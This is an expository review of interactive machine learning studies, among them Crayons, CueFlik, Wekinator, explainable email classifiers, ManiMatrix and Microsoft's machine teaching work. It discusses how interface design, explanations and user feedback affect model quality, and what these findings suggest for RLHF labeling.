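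Accuracy also becomes harder to measure. Suppose the edge of a hand covers 5% of a picture but receives half of the paint, because most mistakes occur there. A classifier that gets 70% of edge pixels and 99% of all others right is 97.6% accurate on the whole picture, but only 84.5% accurate on the painted pixels. Testing on painted pixels can also make the classifier look better than it is. If the system sets some of them aside for testing, most will have nearly identical neighbours in the training set.

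In *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues found a similar conflict by simulating users who label documents. Choosing documents non-randomly improved the classifier but made it harder to estimate its performance without bias. Letting users search for relevant documents helped most when such documents were rare, and it did not make the classifier worse on new text. Setting aside a random sample for testing would avoid the bias, but the user would have to label examples that do little to improve the model.

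### Adding guidance to Crayons

Crayons itself gave designers no advice on where to paint or when to stop. The version used in the experiment could indicate when a classifier had reached 98% accuracy, but only because Fails and Olsen had already labeled every pixel, which is work Crayons was meant to spare designers.

Aaron Pace took up both problems in a master's thesis at Brigham Young, *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*. Pace compared seven active learning techniques in simulations and with users. Three of them, designed for Crayons, performed about as well as the other four and needed much less computation, which matters when the designer is waiting for the next classifier. This result compares ways of giving guidance with one another, so it doesn't show how much guidance helps someone who can already see the mistakes. Pace also proposed an overview display of the system's "confusion",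 which could direct designers to pictures they had neglected and still let them decide what to paint.

Pace tested four ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy, to help designers decide when to stop. Three traditional methods were ineffective in Crayons, possibly because designers do not paint pixels at random. The fourth was a better guide to whether the classifier was finished, both in simulations and with users. It used the same calculation as the three new active learning techniques, so Crayons could suggest where to paint and estimate progress with little extra computation.

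## Systems that let people teach search engines and musical instruments, 2004 to 2011

A designer using Crayons could see the classifier's mistakes on the picture. Later systems applied the same cycle of training, viewing and correcting to things nobody can take in at a glance, such as a thousand search results or all the gestures a musician might make. Their developers had to choose what to show users, and this choice affected how good the trained model was.

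In 2004, Anind Dey and colleagues presented a CAPpella, a system that learned to detect everyday situations. Users taught it by demonstrating a situation in a place fitted with sensors, which let them set up applications that respond to what is happening around them. In *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) cite a CAPpella and Crayons as early evidence that interactive machine learning is useful. They add that researchers still knew little about how to design the interaction, including which examples people should give and how they can tell what the system has learned. They studied these questions with an image search tool called CueFlik.

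### How CueFlik learns a visual concept

An image search for "stereo" returns product photos mixed with many other related pictures. A search engine could offer a filter for product photos, but its developers can't foresee every filter people will want. In *CueFlik* (2008), Fogarty, Tan and colleagues described a program that lets people make their own.

The user searches by keyword and drags in images that fit the concept (positive examples) and images that do not (negative examples). CueFlik reorders up to 1,000 results to match, and the user adds examples until the order looks right. The user can then apply the finished filter, which Fogarty and colleagues call a rule, to other searches. In one of their illustrations, a "scenic" rule trained on pictures of mountains also brought scenic views to the top of a search for "water".

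CueFlik has to work out which kind of similarity the user has in mind, since two photos can match in colour and differ in shape. It compares images by hue, saturation, brightness, edges, overall shape and texture. For brightness, it counts how many pixels fall into each range from dark to light and compares the counts. It then adds the separate distances into one:

D(i, j) = w₁d₁(i, j) + w₂d₂(i, j) + …

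Each d is the distance between images i and j on one measure, and each w is the weight of that measure. Developers of similar programs usually tune the distance by hand for the problem they are solving. CueFlik's developers could not, because they did not know what concept a user would teach. Treating all the measures equally would have required a very large number of examples for even a simple rule. CueFlik therefore chooses the weights that minimise

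(sum of D over pairs of positive examples) + (sum of D over pairs of negative examples) + ln(sum of e^(−D) over all pairs)

The sums over positive and negative pairs are small when images with the same label are close together, and the logarithm is small when images in general are far apart. To keep the total low, CueFlik gives the most weight to measures on which images with the same label are alike and images with different labels differ. If every positive example is mostly yellow, the positive examples have nothing else in common, and the negative examples are not yellow, CueFlik gives hue a large weight and the other measures small ones. If the yellow images also happen to be close-ups, it gives shape some weight too, even if the user doesn't care about shape.

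To rank the results, CueFlik finds each image's distance to the nearest positive example, dP, and to the nearest negative example, dN:

score = 1 − dP / (dP + dN)

An image at a distance of 1 from the nearest positive example and 3 from the nearest negative one scores 0.75. An image equally close to both scores 0.5. Because only the nearest example of each kind counts, one unusual example can change the score of every image that resembles it. A new example can also change the weights, and therefore the whole ranking.

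Users judge a rule by looking at the images and never see the weights. When participants in an experiment could choose their own concepts, one rule they made was for "sports action shots". It worked surprisingly well, even though CueFlik can't recognise sport, because action shots among the results for "football" or "basketball" tend to look different from the other pictures. They may be close-ups of a player, for example, with little of the field visible. Participants had more trouble when they refined a good visual rule with images that were related in meaning but looked different, because the order of the results then changed in ways they could not predict.

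### Showing only the best and worst matches

Fogarty and colleagues tested how much of the ranking CueFlik users should see. Some interfaces displayed every result in order, while others displayed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. Each display had three versions, which differed in their use of active learning. One showed ten images with uncertain classifications in a separate panel, one mixed such images in with the others, and one left them out. Twelve volunteers used all six interfaces.

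For each task, a volunteer received a printed sheet of ten target images with a label such as "product photo", and had up to two and a half minutes to train a rule that would rank the targets highly. CueFlik hid the targets from the search results, so volunteers could not use them as examples or see where their rule ranked them. The researchers measured a rule's quality by how far it raised the targets' average rank.

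Volunteers who saw only the best and worst matches trained better rules, with fewer examples and in less time. The improvement in quality is the least certain of these results, since a difference at least as large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the two displays were equally good. The images chosen by active learning had no detectable effect on quality.

Fogarty and colleagues suggest that a full ranking draws attention to the uncertain images in the middle, so people keep adding examples to fix small inconsistencies. Because these images are unusual, CueFlik may then begin to learn from irrelevant features. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, it is a problem for active learning, in which the system selects uncertain items for people to label. But volunteers were free to ignore the uncertain images, so the experiment doesn't show what would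 have happened if they had been required to label them.

Rules also worked in searches other than the one that produced them. When volunteers reused one rule across three related searches, they gave an average of 17.4 examples, compared with 24.2 when they started afresh each time. They also took 119 seconds instead of 134, with no significant difference in quality.

### Showing a varied sample

The best-matching images closely resemble those the user has already labeled, so labeling more of them adds little information. In *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2009), Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues tried to find images informative for both the user and the algorithm.

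The researchers called their displays overviews. CueFlik first divided the search results into images the current rule accepted and images it rejected. It then built a sample of each group, at each step adding an image that was unlike those already in the sample but typical of those still outside it. Another version identified the main ways the images varied and showed a spectrum for each. The researchers also tried both versions with similar images beside the selected ones, to help users see what each selected image was meant to represent.

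Twenty people used the four overviews and the earlier display of best and worst matches. Every interface showed 84 images, half accepted and half rejected, and participants had up to four minutes per task. The study recorded the targets' average rank among about 1,000 images (lower is better) at the end and when the rule first came within 5% of its best.

| Measure | Best and worst matches | Overviews |
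|---|---|---|
| Average target rank at the best point | 149 | 128 |
| Time to reach the best point | 120 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Average target rank at the end | 223 | 178 |
| Total training time | 176 seconds | 197 seconds |

The overviews produced better rules at both points. The difference in time to the best point was not significant, and participants labeled about the same number of images with either kind of display, so the improvement seems to have come from better examples. The variety of those examples probably explains much of the improvement. Overviews that used part of the screen to show close neighbours ended with an average target rank of 197, compared with 159 for those without them, and some participants complained about near-duplicates.

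With every interface, people kept training after their rule had passed its best. One remarked that "as I kept going it did worse". For people who saw the best and worst matches, stopping at the best point would have improved the average rank by 74 places, whereas switching to overviews improved the final rank by only 45. The 74-place figure exaggerates what users could have gained by stopping in time, because when scores go up and down, the best one will look better than the last even without a steady decline. Participants also could not see their scores while they worked.

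### Letting users undo their examples

In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) let CueFlik users compare versions of a rule and revise their work if the rule got worse. Users could undo and redo steps, remove examples, or return to an earlier version by clicking on it in a history.

The history showed each version's top images and plotted an estimate of its accuracy. CueFlik estimated accuracy by leave-one-out cross-validation. It set aside one labeled image, trained on the rest, checked whether the resulting rule classified the set-aside image correctly, and repeated this for every labeled image.

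According to the 2011 summary by Amershi and colleagues, people with the history spent more time and performed more actions but did not train better rules. They tended to treat the plot as something to maximise, and one participant "wanted the graph to go up instead of concentrating on" the results. The plot was a poor target because it covered only images the user had labeled. Adding near-copies of images the rule already classified correctly could raise the estimate without changing the order of the other results. Too much training on a reward model's scores causes a similar problem in RLHF.

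Undo was more successful. Participants used some form of revision in 68% of the tasks that allowed it, and they ended with better rules than without it, in the same amount of time. The 2011 summary presents the better rules as a general result, but the 2010 paper claims them only for difficult concepts. One participant compared working without revision to "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". In every version of the interface, rules still got somewhat worse after reaching their best point.

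In CueFlik, a correct label can still harm the rule, for example if a yellow close-up leads the system to give weight to shape. Undo can therefore help even an oracle, whose labels are always correct. For the same reason, Amershi and colleagues wanted users to consider how different labels would affect the system, as well as which category each image belongs to.

Within each experiment, every interface used the same learning algorithm and image measures, so the differences in quality came from what people saw and what they could do in response.

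### Training a musical instrument with Wekinator

CueFlik users had a fixed set of images to look through, but a musician designing a new instrument has no fixed set of gestures, because the instrument has to respond to ones that nobody has made yet. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, studied how musicians handled this problem with Wekinator, a program that learns to turn gestures into sounds.

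The musician chooses the settings for a sound and records a gesture to go with it, using a webcam, motion sensor or game controller. From a few such pairs, Wekinator trains a neural network, a model made of many simple connected units, to predict the sound settings from the gesture. The network interpolates, producing settings for gestures between the recorded ones. If a lowered hand goes with a deep drone and a raised hand with a bright tone, a hand moving slowly upwards passes through sounds that the musician never chose. Wekinator can also train classifiers to trigger a separate sound for each kind of gesture.

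This was useful because the sound programs that composers used most often had nine or more settings that affected one another. The composers had found these programs hard to control by adjusting settings on screen or writing code.

Fiebrink and colleagues observed seven composers at Princeton University, who met weekly for ten weeks and helped improve the software. They also studied 21 students who each built two instruments for a course, and a professional cellist who trained eight classifiers to recognise bow movements from sensors in the bow. Retraining usually took a few seconds at most. The students retrained their models an average of 4.1 times per task and the cellist 3.7 times, mostly after changing the training examples.

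### Judging a model by playing it

Wekinator users could check a model by running cross-validation or by playing it, which Fiebrink and colleagues call direct evaluation. The composers only played their models. On average, students ran cross-validation once per task and played the model 4.8 times. The cellist's averages were 1.8 and 5.4, but the researchers had asked her to play every new version so that she could rate it.

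Playing let users judge qualities that an accuracy figure leaves out. The cellist was more forgiving of confusions that a human cellist might easily make, and many composers and students didn't mind errors on gestures they would never perform. The cellist also wanted the label to change once, without flickering, as her bow moved from one end to the other, but she cared less about exactly where it changed. She looked at the model's confidence too, and once said "Come on, be more sure than that!" to a classifier that was right but unsure.

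The composers often wanted surprise and complexity from a model, which would be faults in most machine-learning projects. They would pair a few gestures with sounds they liked, then explore the movements in between for sounds they had not imagined. Some added examples to make the relationship between movement and sound more complicated, because that felt more like playing an acoustic instrument.

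The cellist also often gave lower ratings to versions of a classifier that had higher cross-validation accuracy, even though accuracy was very important to her. Fiebrink and colleagues compared her ratings with cross-validation accuracy for the six classifiers she had trained at least three times. The correlation was negative for four classifiers (−0.44 to −0.74) and positive for the other two (0.65 and 0.93). These figures come from one person and sometimes from very few versions of a classifier, so their exact values mean little.

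The reasons for the disagreement are better evidence. In an early set of examples for horizontal bow position, every example of one category had the wrong label. A model could easily learn these labels and reproduce them on the held-out examples in cross-validation, which had the same error, but it was useless to play. In other cases, the cellist had probably changed something besides the movement she meant to teach, such as which string she played, and the model had learned that instead. Cross-validation could not reveal this because the string predicted the correct label throughout her examples. She found the problems by playing, corrected them, and eventually rated all four classifiers 10 out of 10.

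Fiebrink and colleagues also question the usual preference for algorithms that tolerate some errors on the training examples to do better on new data. A musician may add an example to change what the model does with one gesture, and an algorithm that treats the example as noise will ignore the correction. Overfitting, which Wu and colleagues found in text classifiers, is less of a risk for a musician, who can perform only the gestures that work.

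### How users and models changed each other

Wekinator did not teach machine learning, but users learned from how their models behaved. Ten of the 21 students reported learning to provide clearer examples, such as tilting a motion sensor all the way instead of halfway. Some worked out that they needed roughly equal numbers of examples for each extreme, which the course had not taught them. The cellist learned to vary the string, speed and bow position for movements that were easy to classify, and to start by keeping such things constant for harder ones.

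Users changed their goals too. Twelve students switched to different gestures after their first attempts failed or after a model did something useful and unexpected. After a classifier for three bow speeds worked well, the cellist decided to try five.

She even changed her playing. One model kept confusing two bouncing strokes, ricochet and spiccato, and she found that her spiccato was too similar to her ricochet. After she corrected it, the model told the strokes apart better and the cello sounded better. Amershi and colleagues use the Wekinator studies to argue that researchers cannot study an interactive learning system separately from its users, because each influences the other.

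This adaptation makes user satisfaction harder to interpret. Students gave an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 when asked whether they had been able to create models that learned what they wanted. Some had changed what they wanted along the way, so the rating doesn't show how often Wekinator could learn their original ideas. That may not matter to a musician who prefers the new idea.

### Whether the findings apply to larger models

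These studies used small models, and the CueFlik tasks lasted only minutes. People could try an example, see its effect and remove it, which RLHF labelers usually cannot do.

Wekinator users also had more control over the goal than RLHF labelers do. They built instruments for themselves, so they were free to change their minds about what the model should do. Fiebrink and colleagues expect the approach to work best where people have this freedom or can adapt their own behaviour to the model. If RLHF labelers start to favour answers that are easy for the model to produce, they replace the goal of the people who will use it.

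In all the measured CueFlik tasks of 2008 and 2009, the researchers chose the concepts and the target images, and scored the rules against those images. In this respect the experiments are closer to RLHF than the tool's purpose would suggest. The display can therefore affect the quality of the model even when the people teaching it did not choose the goal.

The displays themselves are harder to apply to language models. A person can look over 84 images in a few seconds, but 84 answers of 300 words each would take about 100 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. Developers could show labelers a much smaller sample of the answers that a reward model scores highest and lowest, without retraining the language model. The CueFlik results make this worth testing, but they don't show that it would work for text.

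Direct evaluation also depends on knowing how people will use the model. A cellist can test a classifier with the movements she plans to perform, but someone labeling data for a language model cannot anticipate everything that millions of users will ask.

The weakness the cellist found in cross-validation does not depend on model size. Suppose most labelers prefer answers that hedge too much, as Ouyang and colleagues suspected of theirs. A reward model that learns this preference will do well on comparisons set aside for testing, because the same labelers made them. Developers would have to read the language model's answers to find the fault.

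## What people want to tell a learner besides labels, 2007 to 2017

CueFlik users could not tell the program to ignore shape, and had to correct its weights indirectly by choosing more images. Between 2007 and 2017, several research groups let people instruct a model more directly, such as by naming the words a classifier should consider or the errors it should avoid. These instructions often improved the model, but sometimes made it worse even when they were sound.

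### Free-form corrections to an email classifier

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, used paper mock-ups so that no interface would limit what people could suggest. Thirteen students without computer science backgrounds received printed emails that had belonged to an employee of the energy company Enron. Each email came with the folder a classifier had chosen for it and an explanation of the choice. The students could rearrange the papers, write on them and propose anything that might improve the system.

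The explanations took three forms. One showed the rule used to choose the folder, such as one based on the sender. Another listed the words in the email that counted for and against the folder. The third showed a similar email from the training set. Nine of the 13 students found the rules easiest to understand, but six preferred one of the other forms. The words that counted against a folder confused people, and only four students could predict where the similarity-based version would file a new message.

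Amershi and colleagues put the total at about 500 pieces of feedback, but that figure appears to cover every remark the researchers coded, including praise and expressions of confusion. There were 331 criticisms and suggested changes.

| Kind of change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in company news |
| Change a word's importance | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
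| Read the text differently | 10% | Treat forms of the same word as one |
| Combine features | 5% | Recognise a first and last name together |
| Use relationships | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 16% | Use equal numbers of words for and against |

About half of these suggestions drew on common sense or knowledge of Enron. One student, for example, wanted a message in the news folder because the company's chairman had sent it. A classifier could hardly have learned from the study's 122 emails that a chairman is important.

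Stumpf and colleagues judged that existing algorithms could use about a quarter of the suggestions without major changes. These suggestions concerned words, their weights or their combinations, and required only knowledge of English. Another quarter were of the same kinds but also required common sense. The rest needed new research. An ordinary email classifier processes one message at a time, so it cannot use the advice about replies.

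Labels leave out even more when the category is a matter of taste. In *Towards recognizing "cool"* (2012), Curran, Moore and colleagues asked 12 people to explain what made the cars in photographs "cool", "cute" or "classic". Their explanations contained 229 different combinations of car parts and properties, and only six descriptions came up for all three categories. "Small" dominated the explanations of "cute", while people used nearly three times as many properties to explain "cool" as to explain "cute". Someone who labels a car "cool" may therefore mean that it is aerodynamic or that it has some other property.

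Curran and colleagues also cite earlier findings that programs for recognising visual attributes can get worse as more people contribute labels, because people see the same attribute differently. RLHF also pools judgments from many people, and the qualities they judge, such as helpfulness, are at least as hard to define. A pairwise comparison records which answer a labeler preferred but not why.

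### Turning advice into training data

One way to use advice is as a constraint on the model. If a user says "interview" is important for the résumé folder, the training algorithm must give that word a positive weight there. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, tried this with the advice students had written on the paper mock-ups. They used only the 65% of suggestions that were about which words to consider and how much weight to give them.

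When the advice came from the students' responses to lists of words, the constraints made the classifier about 5% less accurate, on average, than training on the corrected folders alone. Much of the advice was correct but redundant. The classifier had already learned, for instance, that "enron" was a good word for the folder Enron News. Some students named too few words to change any decisions. In other cases, the constraints kept the algorithm from finding weights that fitted the rest of the data.

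The researchers had more success with a method they called user co-training, which turns a user's keywords into a simple second classifier. That classifier labels some of the unsorted email, and the main classifier then trains on those labels. With the same keyword advice, user co-training improved accuracy for 11 of the 13 students. The test covered only two folders, and each student's advice came from at most 11 emails.

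Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008), built a version of this method into a working email program. Users could add keywords, remove them or raise their weights. For each unsorted message, the program scored every folder by adding up the weights of the user's keywords for that folder that appeared in the message. Suppose a user gives "interview" a weight of 1.6 and "position" 0.8 for the résumé folder, and "meeting" 0.5 for company news. A message with all three words scores 2.4 for résumés and 0.5 for news, a lead of 1.9. The program took the ten messages with the largest leads and added each to the training set under its highest-scoring folder.

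This lets a few keywords add many labels, but one bad keyword can also add several wrong ones at once. In the experiment, 43 students each had 40 minutes to sort up to 50 emails, and 30 of their logs survived. A classifier trained on both the students' folder choices and their keywords was more accurate than one trained on folder choices alone for 60% of the students. The largest gain was 45% and the largest loss 47%. Students who took more time between emails tended to get better results, so some of the variation probably reflects how carefully they chose their words.

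Some of the instability came from the classifier itself, which started with only ten emails in each of five folders. One student's classifier recognised many of the emails about computer systems after 50 training examples but almost none after 51. The other students' classifiers went through similar unstable periods.

The program highlighted in red every email whose predicted folder had changed. Twelve of the 43 students complained that a small adjustment could refile most of the inbox, and one described the work as "1 step forward, 2 steps back at times". Another 16 complained that the program learned too little from their changes. Interactive machine learning is supposed to make small updates that people can follow, but here the size of the update after a small change depended on how stable the classifier was.

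### Asking a classifier why

*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an email program whose users could correct its decisions by editing its explanations. Users could choose from nine questions, such as why a message would go to one folder and not another. For three of the questions, the answer included a chart with a bar for each of the roughly 6,000 words in the email collection. Users could drag a bar up to make a word more important for a folder, or down to make its absence more important. The program then updated its predictions for the whole inbox.

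Kulesza and colleagues rejected user co-training because it could give a word a different weight from the one the user asked for. Students in the 2008 study had found this frustrating. The new program set each weight close to the value the user chose.

The effects of users' instructions were no easier to predict when the classifier followed them more exactly. The classifier used naive Bayes, which multiplies the probabilities that messages in a folder contain or lack each word. The position of a bar showed the probability that a message in the folder contains the word. Suppose a user sees a bankruptcy notice in the wrong folder and raises "creditor" from 30% to 90% for the bankruptcy folder. The notice contains the word, so its score for that folder triples. But the probability that a bankruptcy message lacks the word has fallen from 70% to 10%, so every message without it now has a seventh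 of its former score for that folder. The classifier may therefore move other bankruptcy notices out of the folder.

Twenty-two students worked with the program in pairs for 40 minutes. The researchers recorded their conversations and counted every time a pair ran into difficulty. On average, each pair did so 29 times while filing 16 messages, and as often at the end of the session as at the beginning.

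The most common problem, at 40% of the total, was choosing which word or message to adjust. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" in turn and rejected each because it could also appear in another folder. Another 28% of the problems concerned how a change would affect other predictions. Students had much less trouble with the bars. In 42% of requests for information, they wanted specific advice on what to change, by how much and with what result.

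Some valid corrections made the classifier worse. Students who worked on one folder at a time gave that folder many more examples than the others. The classifier learned that folder well but overfitted the few examples in the others. Most new messages looked unlike those few examples, so the classifier put them in the large folder. If a student tried to repair a small folder by adjusting words for one message, the classifier could overfit that folder even more. Kulesza and colleagues found no general solution. More examples would help, but many real email folders contain only a few messages.

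The experiment doesn't show whether the students improved their classifiers overall. They had not written or received the emails and often had to guess where a message belonged, so Kulesza and colleagues did not think accuracy could be measured objectively. The students' median rating of their own success was three out of five. Amershi and colleagues later wrote that most participants significantly increased their classifiers' accuracy, which goes beyond the original results. A separate experiment by the same group provides better evidence, on a task that depended less on personal judgment. People who told a classifier which words mattered ended with significantly more accurate results than people who only labeled examples.

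### Teaching people how the learner works

A better understanding of the system might help people who have trouble choosing what to correct. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested this in *Tell me more?* (2012) with a music recommender that users could adjust by rating songs or asking for music with particular features. Amershi and colleagues describe a 15-minute tutorial on how the recommender worked and how each control would affect it.

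Participants quickly formed accurate ideas of how the recommender chose songs, and those whose understanding improved most were also more satisfied with its choices. This correlation is evidence against the assumption that end users would find details of how the system works tedious or too difficult. It does not show that better understanding caused the satisfaction, since people who liked the recommendations may have put more effort into learning about the system.

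In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza and colleagues combined explanation and correction in a new text classifier, EluciDebug. To address several of the earlier problems, it was designed to explain its decisions fully without overwhelming users, honour their corrections, and let them reverse their changes. It started with a short list of informative words, and users could add their own.

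The researchers compared EluciDebug with a system that learned only from labels, in an experiment with 77 people. EluciDebug users scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood their system, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The task was to separate hockey messages from baseball messages, where many words clearly belong to one sport. People may gain less from naming words when the categories overlap, as the Enron folders did.

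### Stating which errors matter

A classifier can have accurate probabilities and still make decisions its user dislikes. ManiMatrix, which Kapoor and colleagues presented in 2010, lets the user address this through a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each predicted one. Each cell counts one kind of correct or incorrect decision, and the user can click an arrow in the cell to request more or fewer of them. ManiMatrix then adjusts the boundaries between the categories and shows which other counts have risen or fallen.

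The program treats these requests as statements about the cost of each error. If P(j) is the probability that an item belongs to category j, and C(j, k) is the cost of placing an item from category j in category k, then

expected cost of choosing k = sum over j of P(j) × C(j, k)

and the program chooses the category with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a message has a 50% chance of being company news, a 30% chance of being personal and a 20% chance of being a résumé. Correct decisions cost nothing and ordinary errors cost one. The last column shows what happens if misfiling a résumé costs five.

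| Folder chosen | Expected cost if all errors are equal | Expected cost if misfiling a résumé costs five |
|---|---|---|
| Company news | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Personal | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Résumés | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The message moves from news to résumés, although the estimated probability of each category has not changed. This is why Amershi and colleagues describe ManiMatrix as letting people manipulate the learning objective. The costs determine which decision is best when the learner is unsure, and they cannot be inferred from correct labels, however many there are.

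Horvitz, a co-author of the ManiMatrix study, had used the same reasoning to set LookOut's thresholds, but ManiMatrix users could also see how many errors of each kind their choices would produce. In a study with people new to machine learning, participants quickly adjusted the boundaries as they wished. The counts are less informative when they come from few examples, so a cell based on three résumés is a poor guide to the next hundred.

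RLHF labelers usually have no separate way to state such priorities. If a labeler prefers a blunt but correct answer to a polite but mistaken one, the choice reflects both how they judge each answer and how much they value accuracy relative to tone, and a single reward model learns the two together. Developers who later want to give accuracy more weight may need new comparisons or a separate accuracy score, whereas a ManiMatrix user could change the balance without relabeling anything.

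### Combining several models

EnsembleMatrix, a 2009 system by Talbot and colleagues, let people combine several existing classifiers into one by deciding how much each should contribute. The combined prediction was a weighted sum of the classifiers' predictions, and the user changed all the weights at once by moving a point around a two-dimensional control. A confusion matrix showed the effect of each change.

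EnsembleMatrix users could divide the matrix into groups of categories and choose different weights for each group. This helps when, for example, one model is good at telling animals apart and another is good at vehicles, because any single set of weights would be a compromise. The method uses people's ability to notice clusters of errors in a picture, and they don't need to know why a model makes those errors.

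Participants in the EnsembleMatrix study ranged from novices to machine-learning experts. In a one-hour session, they built combinations of models about as accurate as the best published combinations for the same set of images. Kulesza and colleagues nonetheless describe EnsembleMatrix as a tool for experts, because someone first has to develop the models it combines.

### Showing labelers context and predictions

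The explanations in these systems helped people correct a model. In 2010, Stephanie Rosenthal and Anind Dey asked whether information from the learner could also help people give accurate labels. They varied what people saw with each request for a label: facts about the item and its context, explanations of those facts, the learner's predicted label, and its uncertainty.

In one of two studies, people sorted strangers' emails and judged whether strangers could be interrupted. In the other, they labeled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. According to Amershi and colleagues, labels in both studies were most accurate when people saw enough context and the learner's prediction, but not how uncertain the learner was. Perhaps people rejected some correct predictions because they were marked as uncertain.

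Showing a prediction also creates a risk of anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. An illustration shows why average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose labelers are right 80% of the time on their own, and that when they see a prediction they accept it without checking in 40% of cases. If the learner is right 90% of the time, the accuracy of the labels rises to

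0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84, or 84%

Labelers working alone would correctly label 80% of the items the learner gets wrong. When they can see the learner's prediction, they correctly label only 48% of these items, because on the rest they accept the learner's mistake or make one of their own. The labels become more accurate overall but less useful for improving the learner. If the learner is right only 60% of the time, overall accuracy also falls, to 72%. Hiding the learner's uncertainty could make anchoring worse, since people then can't tell which predictions most need checking.

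The 2007 email study offers some evidence on how strong the effect is. The students moved 28% of messages out of the classifier's chosen folder, and were usually right to do so. But for 22% of messages, both the students and the classifier disagreed with the email's owner. Stumpf and colleagues suspected that the owner knew things the students did not, or had misfiled some messages, but anchoring could also explain the disagreement.

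Strong anchoring seems unlikely in that study, though. The classifier behind the rules matched the owner's folders for 75% of the whole collection, and the classifier behind the other two kinds of explanation matched them for 60%. If the students had mostly followed the predictions, their final choices should have matched the owner's more often with the better classifier. Instead, they matched 71–72% of the time with all three kinds of explanation. A modest effect is still possible, because the study had 13 students and each classifier came with different explanations.

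Developers can check for anchoring by hiding the prediction on a random sample of items and comparing those labels with the rest. Anchoring became a problem again when language model developers began showing labelers model-written critiques.

### Machine teaching at Microsoft

By the mid-2010s, researchers at Microsoft wanted to bring such tools together in a programme called machine teaching. It aimed to support the person who builds a model by teaching it, whereas most machine-learning research tries to improve the learning algorithm.

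Amershi, Chickering and colleagues presented ModelTracker in 2015. It drew every labeled example as a small box, positioned by the model's score and colored by the example's label. A box with a positive label among the lowest scores therefore stood out as a probable error, and the user could open it to see the example. An accuracy figure of 95% shows how many errors there are, but not whether they share a cause.

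Over six months, machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft used ModelTracker often and at all stages of their work. In a controlled experiment, participants preferred it to traditional tools, but their models performed about equally well with either. The experiment is therefore evidence that the display makes finding errors more convenient, but not that it leads to better models.

In *Machine Teaching* (2017), Patrice Simard and colleagues proposed treating teaching as a form of programming. A programmer can write code without knowing how the compiler turns it into machine code. Similarly, a teacher should be able to supply labels and features without knowing how the learning algorithm uses them. They argued that far more people understand a subject well enough to teach it than understand machine learning, so separating the two skills would let many more people build models.

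Simard and colleagues wanted teachers to decompose concepts the way programmers divide a large task into functions that they can write and test separately. A teacher who wants to find recipes on the web might first teach one model to recognise lists of ingredients and another to recognise cooking instructions, then use their outputs as features in the recipe classifier. The teacher can test each model separately, and people can reuse them in other projects.

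The teacher should also add features in response to errors. Suppose a model's only features are food words, and a recipe and a restaurant review have identical values for them. If the two pages have different labels, no learning algorithm using those features can classify both correctly. The teacher should first check that both labels are right and, if they are, add a feature that distinguishes the pages, such as the presence of measured quantities. In the 2007 email study, students made this kind of correction more than any other, by proposing new words for the classifier to use.

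The comparison with programming has limits. A programmer can usually change the inside of a function without affecting other functions, as long as it returns the same results. A model for ingredient lists is never entirely correct, and the recipe classifier may come to depend on its particular mistakes. Improving the first model can then make the second one worse until someone retrains it. Kulesza's students had a smaller version of this problem when they tried to predict the effects of a single word. Simard and colleagues offered a position and a set of principles, but no experiment showing that teachers who followed them built better models.

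Large language models also learn their own features, so labelers can't add one by naming it. Decomposition doesn't require hand-written features, and researchers later returned to it by splitting judgments of long answers into smaller judgments.

Simard and colleagues also borrowed version control, which records every change to a program so that people can compare versions and restore an earlier one. For a taught model, the record would cover the labels, the features and the category definitions. Teachers often change their minds about a category partway through, a problem that structured labeling tools tried to address. A teacher who decides after 500 labels that cocktail recipes should count can use the record to find the pages labeled under the old definition and correct them.

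## How people choose examples and give feedback when they teach, 2006 to 2012

Before the machine teaching programme set out how people ought to teach a model, experiments studied how people teach without instructions. Many learning algorithms assume that examples arrive at random, or that a reward measures how good an action was. The experiments found that people choose examples deliberately, though rarely in the most efficient way, and that they use rewards to encourage and direct a learner as well as to evaluate it.

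### The fewest examples that identify a concept

Suppose 100 objects are ordered from easiest to hardest to pick up with one hand, and a robot has to learn where the graspable objects end. If the first 40 are graspable, a teacher only has to label object 40 "graspable" and object 41 "not graspable", because no other dividing point fits both labels.

The teaching dimension of a concept, which Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns analysed in 1995, is the smallest number of labeled examples that rules out every other concept the learner is considering. If the concept is a dividing point in a row of objects, the teaching dimension is two, however long the row is, because the teacher can label the objects on either side of the boundary. With 100 objects, an active learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range would need up to seven labels, and a learner given labels in random order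 would need about 67 on average to see both of those objects. Cakmak and Thomaz point out in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010) that an active learner can never learn faster than one with an ideal teacher.

In curriculum learning, the teacher does the opposite, starting with clear cases, such as objects 1 and 100, and working toward the boundary. Psychologists had found that this helps human learners. For example, Japanese listeners got better at telling the English "r" and "l" sounds apart if their training started with exaggerated versions.

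### Where people start

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, tested which of these approaches people take. Thirty-one participants placed photographs of objects along a ruler according to how graspable the objects were, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then taught the concept to a humanlike robot by holding up as few photographs as they felt necessary and saying the label for each. The robot moved its gaze but learned nothing, so participants had no mistakes to respond to.

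Of the 31 people, 20 started with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with something else. None started at or near the boundary. They showed about eight photographs on average, four times the teaching dimension.

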